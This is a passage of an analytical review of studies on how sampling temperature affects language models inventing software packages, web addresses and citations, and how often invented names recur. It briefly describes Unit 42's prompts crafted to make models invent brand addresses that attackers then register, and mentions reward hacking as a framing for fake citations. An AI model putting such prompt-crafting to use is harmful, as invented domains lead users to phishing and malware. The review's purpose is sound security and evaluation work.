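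The largest fall and the largest rise both occurred in Rust. Qwen 1.5B's rate halved, from 63.1% to 31.7%, while DeepSeek 1.3B's rose from 49.1% to 70.7%. DeepSeek 1.3B's rate also rose in the other three languages, by 9 to 12 points. DeepSeek 1.3B's results are the best evidence in the three studies that low temperature can increase inventions.

About half of the packages that DeepSeek 1.3B named under greedy decoding did not exist, compared with under a quarter for Qwen 1.5B. Greedy decoding seems to have excluded real packages that DeepSeek 1.3B would sometimes have named at T = 1.

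### Identical figures for two models

For both DeepSeek 6.7B and Llama 8B, the rates under greedy decoding and sampling at T = 1 are identical to the first decimal in all four languages. These eight matches look like a copying error. DeepSeek 6.7B's sampled rates varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.7 points, so an exact match in even one language would be luck.

A second experiment supports this. When Djire and colleagues planted false package names in the prompts, these models' rates did differ between the two settings. DeepSeek 6.7B's rate in Rust was 66.9% under ordinary sampling and 85.2% under greedy decoding.

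So eight of the nine ties are probably worthless as evidence. Without these two models, the average falls from 30.7% to 25.3%, a somewhat larger improvement than the published one. But much of that improvement comes from Qwen 1.5B. Without it, the average of the remaining five models falls only from 27.5% to 25.7%.

The published counts also imply, oddly, that some models gave about half as many answers as others. Dividing the number of names by the average number per prompt gives about 3,000 answers per language for the Gemma and Qwen models, which matches three runs of 1,000 prompts. The same calculation gives about 1,500 for the DeepSeek models, Llama and Mistral.

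The results split the same way. Greedy decoding lowered the rate in 15 of 16 cases for Gemma and Qwen, but in only 1 of 16 for the other four models. The model families may respond differently to greedy decoding, or the two groups may have gone through different versions of the experiment. If the versions differed, the rise for DeepSeek 1.3B needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Shorter lists

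Greedy decoding also made the models name fewer packages. In Python, Djire and colleagues collected 79,965 names under ordinary sampling and 47,796 under greedy decoding. Based on their rates, about 19,800 names were invented and 60,200 were real under ordinary sampling, compared with about 9,200 and 38,600 under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding removed 53% of the invented packages, but also 36% of the real ones. The Ruby figures are similar.

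Shorter lists alone can lower the invention rate if a model lists the most familiar packages first. For example, if a model invents 20% of the first three names in a list and 70% of later ones, its invention rate is 56% for a list of eleven names and 40% for a list of five, even though the rate at each position is the same.

This may account for part of Qwen 1.5B's improvement. Under ordinary sampling it named almost eleven packages per Rust prompt, and the comparison between settings uses the share of all mentions, in which long lists count more. A typical user would probably have seen an improvement smaller than 31 points, since the average share per prompt was much lower to begin with.

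Losing real packages might not matter if the useful ones remained. Djire and colleagues checked this with their usefulness score, which compares each list with a reference set of suitable packages. It combines the share of listed names that are suitable with the share of suitable packages that are listed. Greedy decoding scored highest with all five reference sets they tried. But the score favors short lists. With the smallest reference set, which contains one package, at most one name in a list of eleven could count as suitable.

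### When the first choice is false

The average result reverses for prompts with planted names. Their mean rate was 73.2% under ordinary sampling and 74.7% under greedy decoding, and greedy decoding had the higher rate in 22 of the 32 combinations. The difference is small, but its direction is what one would expect if the planted name becomes the model's most likely continuation. Djire and colleagues describe the planted name as a strong anchor that methods working only on token probabilities may preserve or amplify.

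### A flat line in Rust

Zheng and colleagues found that the rate of invented crates (Rust packages) hardly changed with temperature, though they had expected it to rise. They assembled 2,794 Rust tasks: 1,001 popular Stack Overflow questions, 793 function descriptions from ten GitHub projects, and 1,000 tasks that a Qwen model wrote from crate descriptions. In their main run at default settings, six models produced 48,494 references to crates, of which 22.2% counted as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate (16.2%) and Claude 4 Opus the highest (26.9%).

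The temperature test covered four models, whose rates of invented packages stayed between 16.2% and 26.1% at every setting. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's rate varied only between 20.65% and 21.10% as the temperature rose from 0 to 5.

They then ran an analysis of variance on the five temperatures that all four models shared (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). This test subtracts each model's average and compares the variation between temperatures with the remaining variation. The ratio of the two, F, is close to 1 if temperature has no effect, and it was 0.92 (with 4 and 12 degrees of freedom, p = 0.49). The differences between models were significant (F = 5.04, p = 0.02).

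The test used only 20 rates, one for each combination of model and temperature. It was also a test for an effect shared by all models. If a higher temperature raised the rate in one model and lowered it in another, these effects would cancel out in the average and add to the unexplained variation. Djire and colleagues' figures include such opposite effects, so a p-value of 0.49 does not show that temperature has no effect on an individual model.

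### Could default truncation explain it?

The flat line up to T = 5 is hard to believe if the temperature acted on all tokens, so something must have restricted Qwen's choices. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and the right token's score is 20 higher than every other token's. At T = 1, the model picks the right token 99.97% of the time. At T = 5, the lead shrinks to 4, and the model picks it about once in 2,750 attempts. The output would be random fragments, with hardly any Rust code from which to extract crates.

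Truncation is a plausible explanation. Zheng and colleagues do not state their truncation settings, but they mention getting the different model sizes from Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Such programs usually truncate by default. Whether truncation would flatten the curve depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature scaling.

Suppose the right token has a probability of 95% at T = 1, nineteen others share the remaining 5% equally, and top-p is 0.9. If the software truncates first, only the right token survives, and its probability is 100% at any temperature. If the software applies T = 5 first, the right token's probability drops to 14.6%. Truncation then discards two of the other tokens, which raises the right token's probability to 16.0%.

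The second order fits the results of Spracklen and colleagues. Their main experiment used a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 20 for the open-source models. If they kept those settings in the temperature test, the models invented more than half of the packages at the highest temperatures despite truncation.

Default truncation could therefore partly explain Qwen's flat line, but only if it was applied before temperature. Even then, temperature would still affect sampling wherever no token reaches 90% probability, which is probably often the case when a model is about to invent a name.

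It would also reveal little about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's servers. Google's interface might have ignored the temperature setting, as Rua and colleagues report for the later Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zheng and colleagues do not describe checking whether the setting took effect.

### What counts as an invented crate

A more serious problem is that many of the counted inventions may not be inventions. Zheng and colleagues classify 45.47% of them as real modules that the code treats as separate crates. A module is a named part of a crate, and most of these modules belong to Rust's standard library. The most frequent "invented crates" were `thread` (1,086 mentions) and `duration` (828), both lower-case forms of standard-library names.

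Zheng and colleagues attribute this to code that uses a module without declaring it. At least some cases may instead be correct code that their method of extracting names misreads. The method treats the first part of any path, such as `tokio` in `tokio::spawn`, as a crate. But a correct Rust program can declare `use std::thread;` at the top and write `thread::spawn` further down. The method would then count `thread` as a crate, and they do not describe a step that looks for the earlier declaration.

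Several other names also look like by-products of the extraction. Five of the ten most frequent names are `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. Each is a standard Rust name with a stray "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character, which programmers write as `\t`. Together they account for 1,348 mentions.

After removing the module errors, Zheng and colleagues found that 86.5% of the remaining mentions were within five single-character edits of a real crate's name. They interpret these as misspellings, often with a missing hyphen, such as `httpresponse` for `http-response` and `servicebuilder` for `service-builder`. But `HttpResponse` and `ServiceBuilder` are also types in widely used Rust libraries, and using them in a program does not refer to a crate. Another of their examples, `myenum`, looks like a type defined in the program itself.

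Some of the errors are probably real. Of the frequent names that were not modules, 38.9% also occur in other languages or platforms, such as `winuser` from the Windows programming interface. Only 25% of the non-module names came from more than one model, compared with 55% of the module names. The difference would make sense if the module names mostly reflect ordinary Rust code, which all models write in much the same way.

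Ordinary code of this kind would appear at any temperature, so the rate would stay flat. It would also explain why model size made little difference, although a larger model has probably learned the names of more crates. Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.4% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion, 64 times as many, and size explained 0.3% of the variation across its six versions (p = 0.91). The larger of two DeepSeek models had a higher rate than the smaller, 21.9% against 18.5%.

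Djire and colleagues asked models for crate names directly and got quite different Rust results. The rate of invented names fell from 63.1% in Qwen 1.5B to 33.7% in Qwen 3B, and from 39.9% in Gemma 1B to 18.5% in Gemma 4B. Greedy decoding changed the Rust rates of two models by more than 20 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models have seen too little Rust for their size or the temperature to matter. The Stack, a public collection of code, contains about 40 gigabytes of Rust, compared with 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript. Scarce training data could well raise the invention rate, but does not explain why temperature would matter for lists of crates and not for references in code. The simpler explanation is that the two studies counted different things.

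### How much disagreement is left

Between T = 0 and T = 1, the studies' results are more similar than they appear. Spracklen and colleagues found a slight advantage for low temperature, Djire and colleagues found an average advantage of about four points, and the Rust study provides little evidence either way. The steep rise occurs above T = 1, a range Djire and colleagues did not test. The main disagreement is between individual models within a single study, where greedy decoding helped Qwen 1.5B a great deal but apparently made DeepSeek 1.3B worse.

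A change in temperature can also help on some prompts and hurt on others. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) sorted ChatGPT's answers to programming tasks into invalid, incorrect and plausible code at temperatures of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2. The share of plausible answers hardly changed. At the two higher temperatures, ChatGPT produced plausible code at least once for more of the tasks, but also failed more often on easy ones. At low temperature it failed some tasks systematically, including some that looked simple. The experiment did not measure packages, but if package names followed the same pattern, the average rate of invention would stay flat while the model kept inventing packages on certain prompts at low temperature.

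Someone who receives an invented package might therefore do better to retry at a higher temperature. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built this into a coding assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B. Their software checked the packages in each answer and, if it flagged any, prompted the model again at a higher temperature. It flagged the first answer to 114 of 300 prompts, and the retry produced an answer with no flagged packages in 28 of those cases (24.6%).

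This is weak evidence for raising the temperature, because Raj and Sahu did not compare it with retrying at the original setting. Some invented names disappear on a second attempt even at the same temperature. About half of their flags were also for real PyPI packages that looked suspicious, so not all 28 successes are cases where the model stopped inventing a name.

### Larger and newer models

None of the three temperature comparisons includes a model released in 2026, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports rates for newer models at their default settings. In April 2026, Churilov ran the Python and JavaScript prompts of Spracklen and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2,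 the only open-weight model, was 4.8%, within the range of the others.

At rates this low, lowering the temperature can prevent fewer invented packages. An experiment on recent large models also suggests that temperature changes their code little. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) generated 352,000 programs with Grok and Claude at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and tested how accurately the settings could be distinguished using the tokens in the code. For Grok, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. For Claude, it was highest when comparing 0.3 with 1, but stayed below 65%. The programs covered only 22 tasks, and the comparison concerned coding style, so rare package names could still have changed without affecting the results much.

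Measuring the effect on such models would take a large experiment. Greedy decoding lowered the average rate measured by Djire and colleagues by about 14% in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 4.5% by only 0.6 percentage points. Churilov could distinguish Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rates were 0.5 points apart, using almost 40,000 answers per model. A test with a few thousand prompts per temperature would probably fail to detect a difference of that size.

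## Do models invent more links and citations at low temperature?

One study found slightly more invented web addresses at a low temperature than at a moderate one, but its counting method could explain the difference. A test on cited sources found that temperature had no effect, though it did not count invented sources separately. Neither result settles the question, because researchers have tested temperature much less on links and citations than on packages.

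In 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on the web addresses that two small commercial models gave when asked about well-known brands. At a temperature of 0.1, 34.64% of the addresses did not exist, compared with 32.52% at 0.7 and 43.10% at 1.5.

### 685,339 prompts about 913 brands

Unit 42 wanted to predict which domains attackers might register to catch visitors sent by a language model, a scheme it calls phantom squatting. A software agent researched the products, portals and developer pages of 913 brands in fields such as finance, healthcare, government and gambling. It then wrote prompts that exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as accepting a false premise or completing a story with official-sounding details. Unit 42 filtered out prompts that were too similar, which left 685,339. One published example is a request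 for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace.

Unit 42 does not name the two models. LLM1 is a "mini-class" model released in April 2025, and LLM2 is a "lite-class" model released in June 2025. Unit 42 reports testing each prompt at all three temperatures and ignoring answers that gave no address. The remaining answers contained 2.1 million unique addresses, of which 809,455 (37.3%) did not exist.

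| | LLM1 | LLM2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique addresses | 1.2 million | about 0.9 million | 2.1 million |
| Share that did not exist | 44.6% | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| *Of those that did not exist:* | | | |
| Invented path on a registered domain | 56.6% | about 35% | 49.7% |
| Invented subdomain | about 37% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| Invented domain | about 7% | 20.0% | 10.8% |

Values marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The two models' overall rates differ by 17 points, eight times the difference between T = 0.1 and T = 0.7. LLM2 has the lower overall rate, but 5.5% of its addresses used invented domains, compared with about 3% for LLM1. Outsiders can register an invented domain but not an invented page on an existing site, so LLM2 may be more dangerous.

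In February 2026, the models produced an address on an unregistered domain that resembled a national postal service's. Someone registered the domain 51 days later and used it to distribute a malicious Android app. Threat intelligence systems flagged 13,229 of the 2.1 million addresses (0.61%) as malicious, and that share stayed between 0.57% and 0.63% across temperatures.

### Could the 2.1-point gap be chance?

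Unit 42 gives no confidence intervals. If each temperature contributed about 700,000 independent addresses, a difference of more than 0.16 points would rarely arise by chance, and a gap of 2.1 points is much larger than that.

But addresses for the same brand are not independent. A model that wrongly assumes a company uses a certain subdomain may repeat the mistake in dozens of answers. The gap would be within the range of chance only if the addresses at each temperature carried as little information as 3,800 independent ones, or about four per brand. That seems unlikely, especially because using the same prompts at every temperature cancels out many of the differences between brands. The way Unit 42 counted is a more serious problem.

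### Repeated addresses count once

The rates are shares of unique addresses, so a real login page that a model gives in fifty answers counts as one address. If a low temperature makes a model repeat its real addresses more, the share of inventions rises even though the model invents no more often. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each temperature, with one address in each:

| | T = 0.7 | T = 0.1 |
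|---|---|---|
| Answers with a real address | 70 | 70 |
| Different real addresses | 62 | 56 |
| Answers with an invented address | 30 | 30 |
| Different invented addresses | 30 | 30 |
| Invented share of all answers | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Invented share of unique addresses | 32.6% | 34.9% |

A user is equally likely to receive an invented address at either temperature, but the share of unique addresses that are invented is 2.3 percentage points higher at the lower temperature. Given the published rates, a fall of about 9% in the number of unique real addresses would explain the whole difference.

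Real addresses probably repeat more than invented ones. A brand has only a few well-known pages, and a model at low temperature may return the same one for many prompts. The invented addresses that Unit 42 lists vary with the wording of the prompt. A question about a payment sandbox produced a `sandbox` subdomain, and one about billing produced a `billing` subdomain.

Citations show a similar pattern. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references and ran each prompt three times. Of the citations a model gave in only one run, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two. Removing duplicates from such data would mostly remove real citations. This is only indirect evidence about Unit 42's link study. Naser repeated the same prompt, while most of Unit 42's duplicates probably came from different prompts about one brand.

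The true gap could also be larger than 2.1 points, if models repeat invented addresses more than real ones at T = 0.1. Some invented domains did recur at every temperature. Counting every mention would settle the question, but Unit 42 doesn't publish that count.

### Ignored answers and leading prompts

Counting only answers that contain an address can also make invention look more common at low temperature. Suppose a model gives an address for 60 of 100 prompts at T = 0.7 and invents 20 of them, then gives 54 at T = 0.1 and invents 19. The invented share of addresses rises from 33.3% to 35.2%, although fewer prompts produce an invented address.

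How often models decline to answer can vary greatly. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest rate of fabricated references per response in Claude Opus 4.8, which answered only about half the time. Unit 42 does not report how many answers it ignored at each temperature.

If the gap is real, it may apply only to prompts written to make the model invent things. Greedy decoding likewise did slightly worse than ordinary sampling when Djire and colleagues planted false package names in the prompts, but better on ordinary prompts. A user who asks for a brand's help page might therefore see no increase in invented links at T = 0.1, or even a decrease.

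The temperature figures also combine the two models, so one may have invented more at T = 0.1 and the other less, as happened among the code models. A change in each model's share of the addresses could also affect the combined rate, because LLM1 invents more. If LLM1's share were 12 points higher at T = 0.1 than at T = 0.7, the combined rate would be 2.1 points higher even if neither model's own rate changed. A shift that large seems unlikely, but separate figures for each model would rule it out.

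### What "does not exist" means for half of the addresses

Unit 42 says it sorted the addresses by DNS lookup, but half of the addresses it classed as nonexistent are invented paths on registered domains, which a DNS lookup cannot detect. Either Unit 42 also requested these pages from the servers, a step it does not describe, or it included addresses that had failed for another reason, such as a missing subdomain.

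If links were checked by sending requests to the servers, refused requests and deleted pages may have been counted as inventions. Rao and colleagues took steps to avoid both errors. Some addresses, perhaps including those of administrative dashboards, may also exist only on a company's internal network, where an outside DNS lookup would not find them.

Unit 42's figures for unregistered domains are also inconsistent. It reports about 250,000 such domains, but only about 87,630 addresses that contain one. Each address contains exactly one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses cannot contain 250,000 domains. The two figures must be based on different definitions.

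The gap between T = 0.1 and T = 0.7 might therefore come entirely from the doubtful path category. Invented domains are the clearest cases, but they make up only 4% of all unique addresses. Unit 42 does not break them down by temperature, so its study cannot show whether a low temperature gives attackers more domains to register.

Palo Alto Networks sells filters against such addresses and advertises them in the report, so it has a reason to make the threat look large. This is more of a reason to doubt the overall rates than to doubt the temperature comparison, because Unit 42 emphasises the rise at T = 1.5 and does not comment on the lower rate at T = 0.7.

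The rise at T = 1.5 is more credible than the gap at the low end because it is five times as large and agrees with the package results, where inventions increased steeply above T = 1. It also shows that the temperature setting took effect in at least one of the models. Counting unique addresses probably exaggerates the size of the rise, because a model can invent any number of different addresses, while a brand has a limited number of pages.

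The dip at moderate temperatures could be real, since a mix of prompts can produce one, as in the earlier worked example. Unit 42's figures are compatible with such a dip but too weak to establish it.

### Cited sources in longer conversations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of temperature on a benchmark in which models must cite their sources. The benchmark contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the first answer, another language model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

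For questions outside programming, software extracts individual claims from the answers and searches the web for the cited sources, reading their full text where necessary. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist, if its details are wrong, or if it does not support what the model wrote, so the measure covers far more than invented sources. For programming questions, a whole answer counts as hallucinated if it contains a nonexistent package, import, function or function argument.

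Fan and colleagues ran two models at more than one temperature, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 in thinking mode and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both without web search. Both date from late 2025 and have since had successors. The table gives the share of claims, or of programming answers, that counted as hallucinated:

| Model and temperature | Legal cases | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
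| GLM-4.7, T = 0 | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | 64.6% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 60.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.7, T = 1 | 69.4% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 | 46.1% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 25.2% | 59.6% |

They call the influence of temperature negligible, which is a fair description of the averages. GLM's average rose by 0.4 points between T = 0 and T = 1, and Claude's fell by 0.4. The largest difference is in GLM's legal answers, where the rate was lowest at the middle temperature, as it was for the addresses in the link study. GLM's other three subjects don't show that dip, so it is probably noise.

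The test could still have missed an effect as large as the 2.1-point gap for links. Each rate is based on up to 1,500 claims, or 600 answers in programming. If these were all independent, chance could move the average by about 1.8 points in either direction. The true margin is wider because claims from the same conversation are related.

A bigger limitation is that we can learn almost nothing about invented sources from the combined rate. Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure for Claude Opus 4.5's research answers. Without web search, 38.6% of the claims had a faulty reference, and 83.9% had content that the source did not support. The combined rate was 84.0%, so hardly any claims failed because of the reference alone.

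The combined rate would stay at 84.0% if a different temperature cut faulty references from 38.6% to 28.6% but the model misdescribed the real sources it cited in their place. A table of faulty references by temperature would be much better evidence, although it would still include real sources cited with a wrong detail, such as the year.

Programming answers are a closer test of invented names, but most of the errors in them involved functions, not packages. The errors changed little with temperature in either model.

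Fan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for most models in their main ranking, but the GPT models did not allow it. They left Gemini 3 at 1.0 because Google warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Lowering Gemini 3's temperature may therefore harm its output even if it has no effect on citations.

They also cite a 2025 study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues in *Communications Medicine*, which they say found that setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations. That study concerned adversarial prompts in clinical decision support, so it is evidence more about false medical details than about invented citations. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small benefit from lowering the temperature.

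*Grounded Optimization* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. When GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, it made an average of 2.48 detected errors per document at T = 0 and 1.80 at T = 1. The totals imply only 25 documents per setting, and the spread across documents was larger than either average, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Citation studies at a single temperature

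Few experiments appear to vary the temperature and count only invented references. Large citation studies tend to compare models, subjects or prompts instead, so they can show how often models invent references at one temperature, but not whether models would invent fewer at another.

The most informative of these studies, Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), used greedy decoding (T = 0) throughout. It tested 12 versions of open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and nine had been trained further to become assistants. Each version answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine under each of four instructions, which gave 43,200 answers.

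When the instruction asked for at least two citations, an estimated 73.7% of the assistants' answers contained at least one citation that was fabricated or did not support the claim. Greedy decoding does not prevent invented citations, just as T = 0.01 did not prevent invented packages.

The figure is high partly because a third of the questions had no correct citation and another third concerned obscure publications. It is also the share of answers with at least one bad reference, so an answer counts even if its other references are correct.

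At this fixed temperature, asking for citations raised the assistants' rate from 34.2% to 73.7%, an increase of 39.5 points. No temperature comparison for links or citations shows an effect close to that size.

The measured rate of invented citations also depended on how citations were checked. When prompts asked for citations, the rate was 57.2% under the procedure that Naboulsi had registered in advance. It rose to 73.7% after a second check of the citations that the first had accepted as real, although the models' answers were the same. A difference of two percentage points between temperatures would therefore mean little if the two sets of answers had been checked differently.

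Naser's results give some reason to expect fewer invented citations at low temperature. If invented citations mostly appear once while real ones recur, each invented one is probably much less likely to be generated than the real ones, so lowering the temperature should favour the real ones. But Naser did not vary the temperature, and the prompts asked for at least eight papers. If a model can produce only five real, suitable citations, it needs three more to meet that request at any temperature, and may invent them.

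Temperature may also have no effect on some parts of a citation. Rao and colleagues describe an early test in which ChatGPT, when prompted again, returned the same fabricated titles with different years and PubMed identifiers, and the identifiers belonged to other articles. A lower temperature might have made the model repeat the same year and identifier for each title, but the titles would still have been fabricated.

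A direct test would run the same prompts at several temperatures, keep the answers in which the model declines, and count every reference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32.5% to 34.6%, it would need about 7,800 independent references at each temperature, and more if many came from the same answers.

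## Why does the same invented name come back?

An invented name usually comes back because it is the model's most likely answer to the prompt. Lowering the temperature can reduce how often a model invents something (its invention rate) and still increase how often it repeats an invention (its persistence).

### Fewer inventions, more repetition

Take two of the prompts from the earlier worked example and run each ten times. For the first (case B), one invented name has a probability of 0.5 at T = 1, and two real names share the rest. For the second (case C), one real name has 0.2 and forty invented names have 0.02 each. On average, the runs give these results:

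| | T = 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt: invented answers | 5 of 10, all the same name | 10 of 10, all the same name |
| Second prompt: invented answers | 8 of 10, mostly different names | 0 of 10 |
| Invention rate | 65% | 50% |
| Chance that an invented name returns in the next run | 20% | 100% |

The last row is an average over all invented answers. At T = 1 it is (5 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.02) / 13, or 20%.

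As temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which gives the same answer to a given prompt on every run, apart from small differences between servers. If that answer contains an invented name, the name comes back every time. This happens whether lowering the temperature raises or reduces the rate of invention.

Repetition can make a low temperature look more dangerous than it is, because a user who sees the same false name ten times in a row is likely to blame the setting. But repetition does help an attacker who registers the invented name. The name invented for the first prompt appears in 5 of the 20 answers at T = 1 and 10 of the 20 under greedy decoding, so the attacker would have twice as many chances to exploit it under greedy decoding, even though fewer of those answers contain an invention.

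### Ten reruns of 500 prompts

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often invented Python package names come back. They drew 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The original name returned all ten times in 43% of cases, two to nine times in 15%, once in 3% and never in 39%. All four models they tested showed peaks at zero and ten.

The peaks suggest that most of the names were either a near-certain answer or a chance draw. If a name has a probability p in each run, it returns in all ten reruns with a probability of p^10 and in none with a probability of (1 − p)^10. A name with p near one half would almost always land somewhere in between, where few names did. A mix of two groups of names comes close to the measured figures, while a single group with the same average does not:

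| Returns in ten reruns | Measured | 58% of names at p = 0.97, 42% at p = 0.01 | All names at p = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 43% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Two to nine | 15% | 15% | 99.3% |
| One | 3% | 4% | 0.3% |
| None | 39% | 38% | under 0.1% |

I chose these probabilities to fit, so the true values are probably more spread out.

 

Lowering the temperature can remove inventions that come from chance draws. The model then gives its most probable answer instead, which may be real or another invention. If an invented name already has a probability of 0.97, lowering the temperature makes it more frequent. Raising the temperature would make that name rarer but would also produce more chance inventions.

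The peak at ten may partly reflect the temperature setting. In the main experiment, the open-source models listed their packages at T = 0.01, and the description of the rerun test gives no temperature. If Spracklen and colleagues kept that setting, a model asked which packages a task needs would return nearly the same list every time. The names that never returned could then come mostly from requests based on the model's own code, which was written at T = 0.7 and changed from run to run. A user who samples package names at T = 0.7 or 1 would probably see fewer of them return every time.

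### Confident errors at five temperatures

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured persistence at several temperatures. Their questions asked for factual entities such as people and places, not packages, so the results apply to package names only by analogy.

They put 22,267 trivia questions to five open-weight assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and to the base models behind them, using greedy decoding. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. They then took 1,000 confident errors from the Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B assistants and drew ten new answers to each question at each temperature:

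| Temperature | Mistral-7B: same error | Mistral-7B: correct answer | Qwen3-8B: same error | Qwen3-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At temperatures up to 0.5, more than 82% of the errors stayed the same in both models. Raising the temperature further made the errors less stable but rarely produced the right answer. Truncating with a top-p of 0.9 at a temperature of 0.7 lowered the two repetition rates by only 0.6 and 0.4 points.

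The exact levels are uncertain because Huang and colleagues describe the repetition figures in two ways. In the main text, 68.4% is the share of errors that kept returning, while in the appendix it is the share of new answers that repeated the error. The appendix's description conflicts with how they selected the errors. A four-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 should appear in about 81% of draws at T = 1 (0.95^4), far above 44.1%.

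The selection also guarantees high persistence, because it picks answers the model was already very likely to give. Confident errors made up only 11% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen3-8B's, and the other wrong answers would presumably vary more.

### How post-training narrows the choice

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can make a model less sensitive to temperature by widening the gaps between token scores. Token probabilities depend only on those gaps divided by the temperature T, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving T. An assistant at T = 1 may therefore behave like its base model at a low temperature.

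Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing with the branching factor:

B = exp(average entropy per token)

A branching factor of 12 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, so a package name late in a long answer may have few likely alternatives.

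Two made-up distributions show why this matters for temperature:

| Probability of the leading token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor of about 12: one token at 40%, twenty at 3% each | 40.0% | 89.9% |
| Branching factor of about 1.2: one token at 95.5%, another at 4.5% | 95.5% | 99.8% |

Halving the temperature greatly changes the first distribution but barely changes the second. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports a similar difference on multiple-choice science questions, though that test scored correct answers rather than invented names. Changing the decoding settings typically moved the results of post-trained models by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for base models.

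Huang and colleagues traced the narrowing through Tülu 3, a series of openly documented models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The second column below converts their entropy for the first token of the answer into an equivalent number of equally likely choices:

| Stage | Choices for the first token | Confident and wrong | Confident and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.5 | 0.28% | 6.49% |
| After training on example answers | 16.7 | 1.16% | 13.25% |
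| After training on preferences | 8.6 | 2.79% | 21.29% |
| After reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 3.83% | 24.62% |

Post-training made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers, but the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 13%.

Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The training loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and Δ measures how far the model has moved towards the better answer. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training keeps raising the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, even when the model lacks the knowledge to tell them apart. This explains why the gap within a training pair grows, but it doesn't by itself prove that the model will become confident in a wrong answer to a different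 question.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Huang and colleagues report 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the assistants as in their base models, but they give two different counts for Qwen3-8B's assistant, 1,768 in one table and 924 in another, apparently for the same questions.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that the narrowing differs greatly between models. Liu drew ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten fell into a single group of similarly worded answers. This happened on 28.5% of questions for the Qwen3-14B assistant, compared with 1.0% for its base model. The rate was 5.5% for a Llama 3.2 assistant, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

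The Tülu 3 results are compatible with this, because a model with about seven effective choices for its first token can still give varied answers. Liu's method also counts answers as different when they say the same thing in different words. In the main experiment, grouping by wording put all ten answers together on 40% of questions, while grouping by meaning did so on 79%. Temperature had a limited effect on the figure for wording, which was 62% at T = 0.3, 40% at T = 1 and 38% at T = 1.5.

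### Domains that recur at every temperature

Unit 42 looked for invented domains that its two models produced at all three temperatures, a property it calls "thermal hallucination persistence". In March 2026, the two models together generated 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. The domain appeared at T = 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. Someone registered it 23 days later for a phishing site that collected payment details and identity documents.

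The domain recurred more reliably than the full addresses. Unit 42 lists three addresses: the one with the subdomain `admin` appeared at every temperature, while those with `sandbox` and `billing` appeared only at 0.7. The domain behind the malicious Android app had appeared in five of the six combinations of model and temperature.

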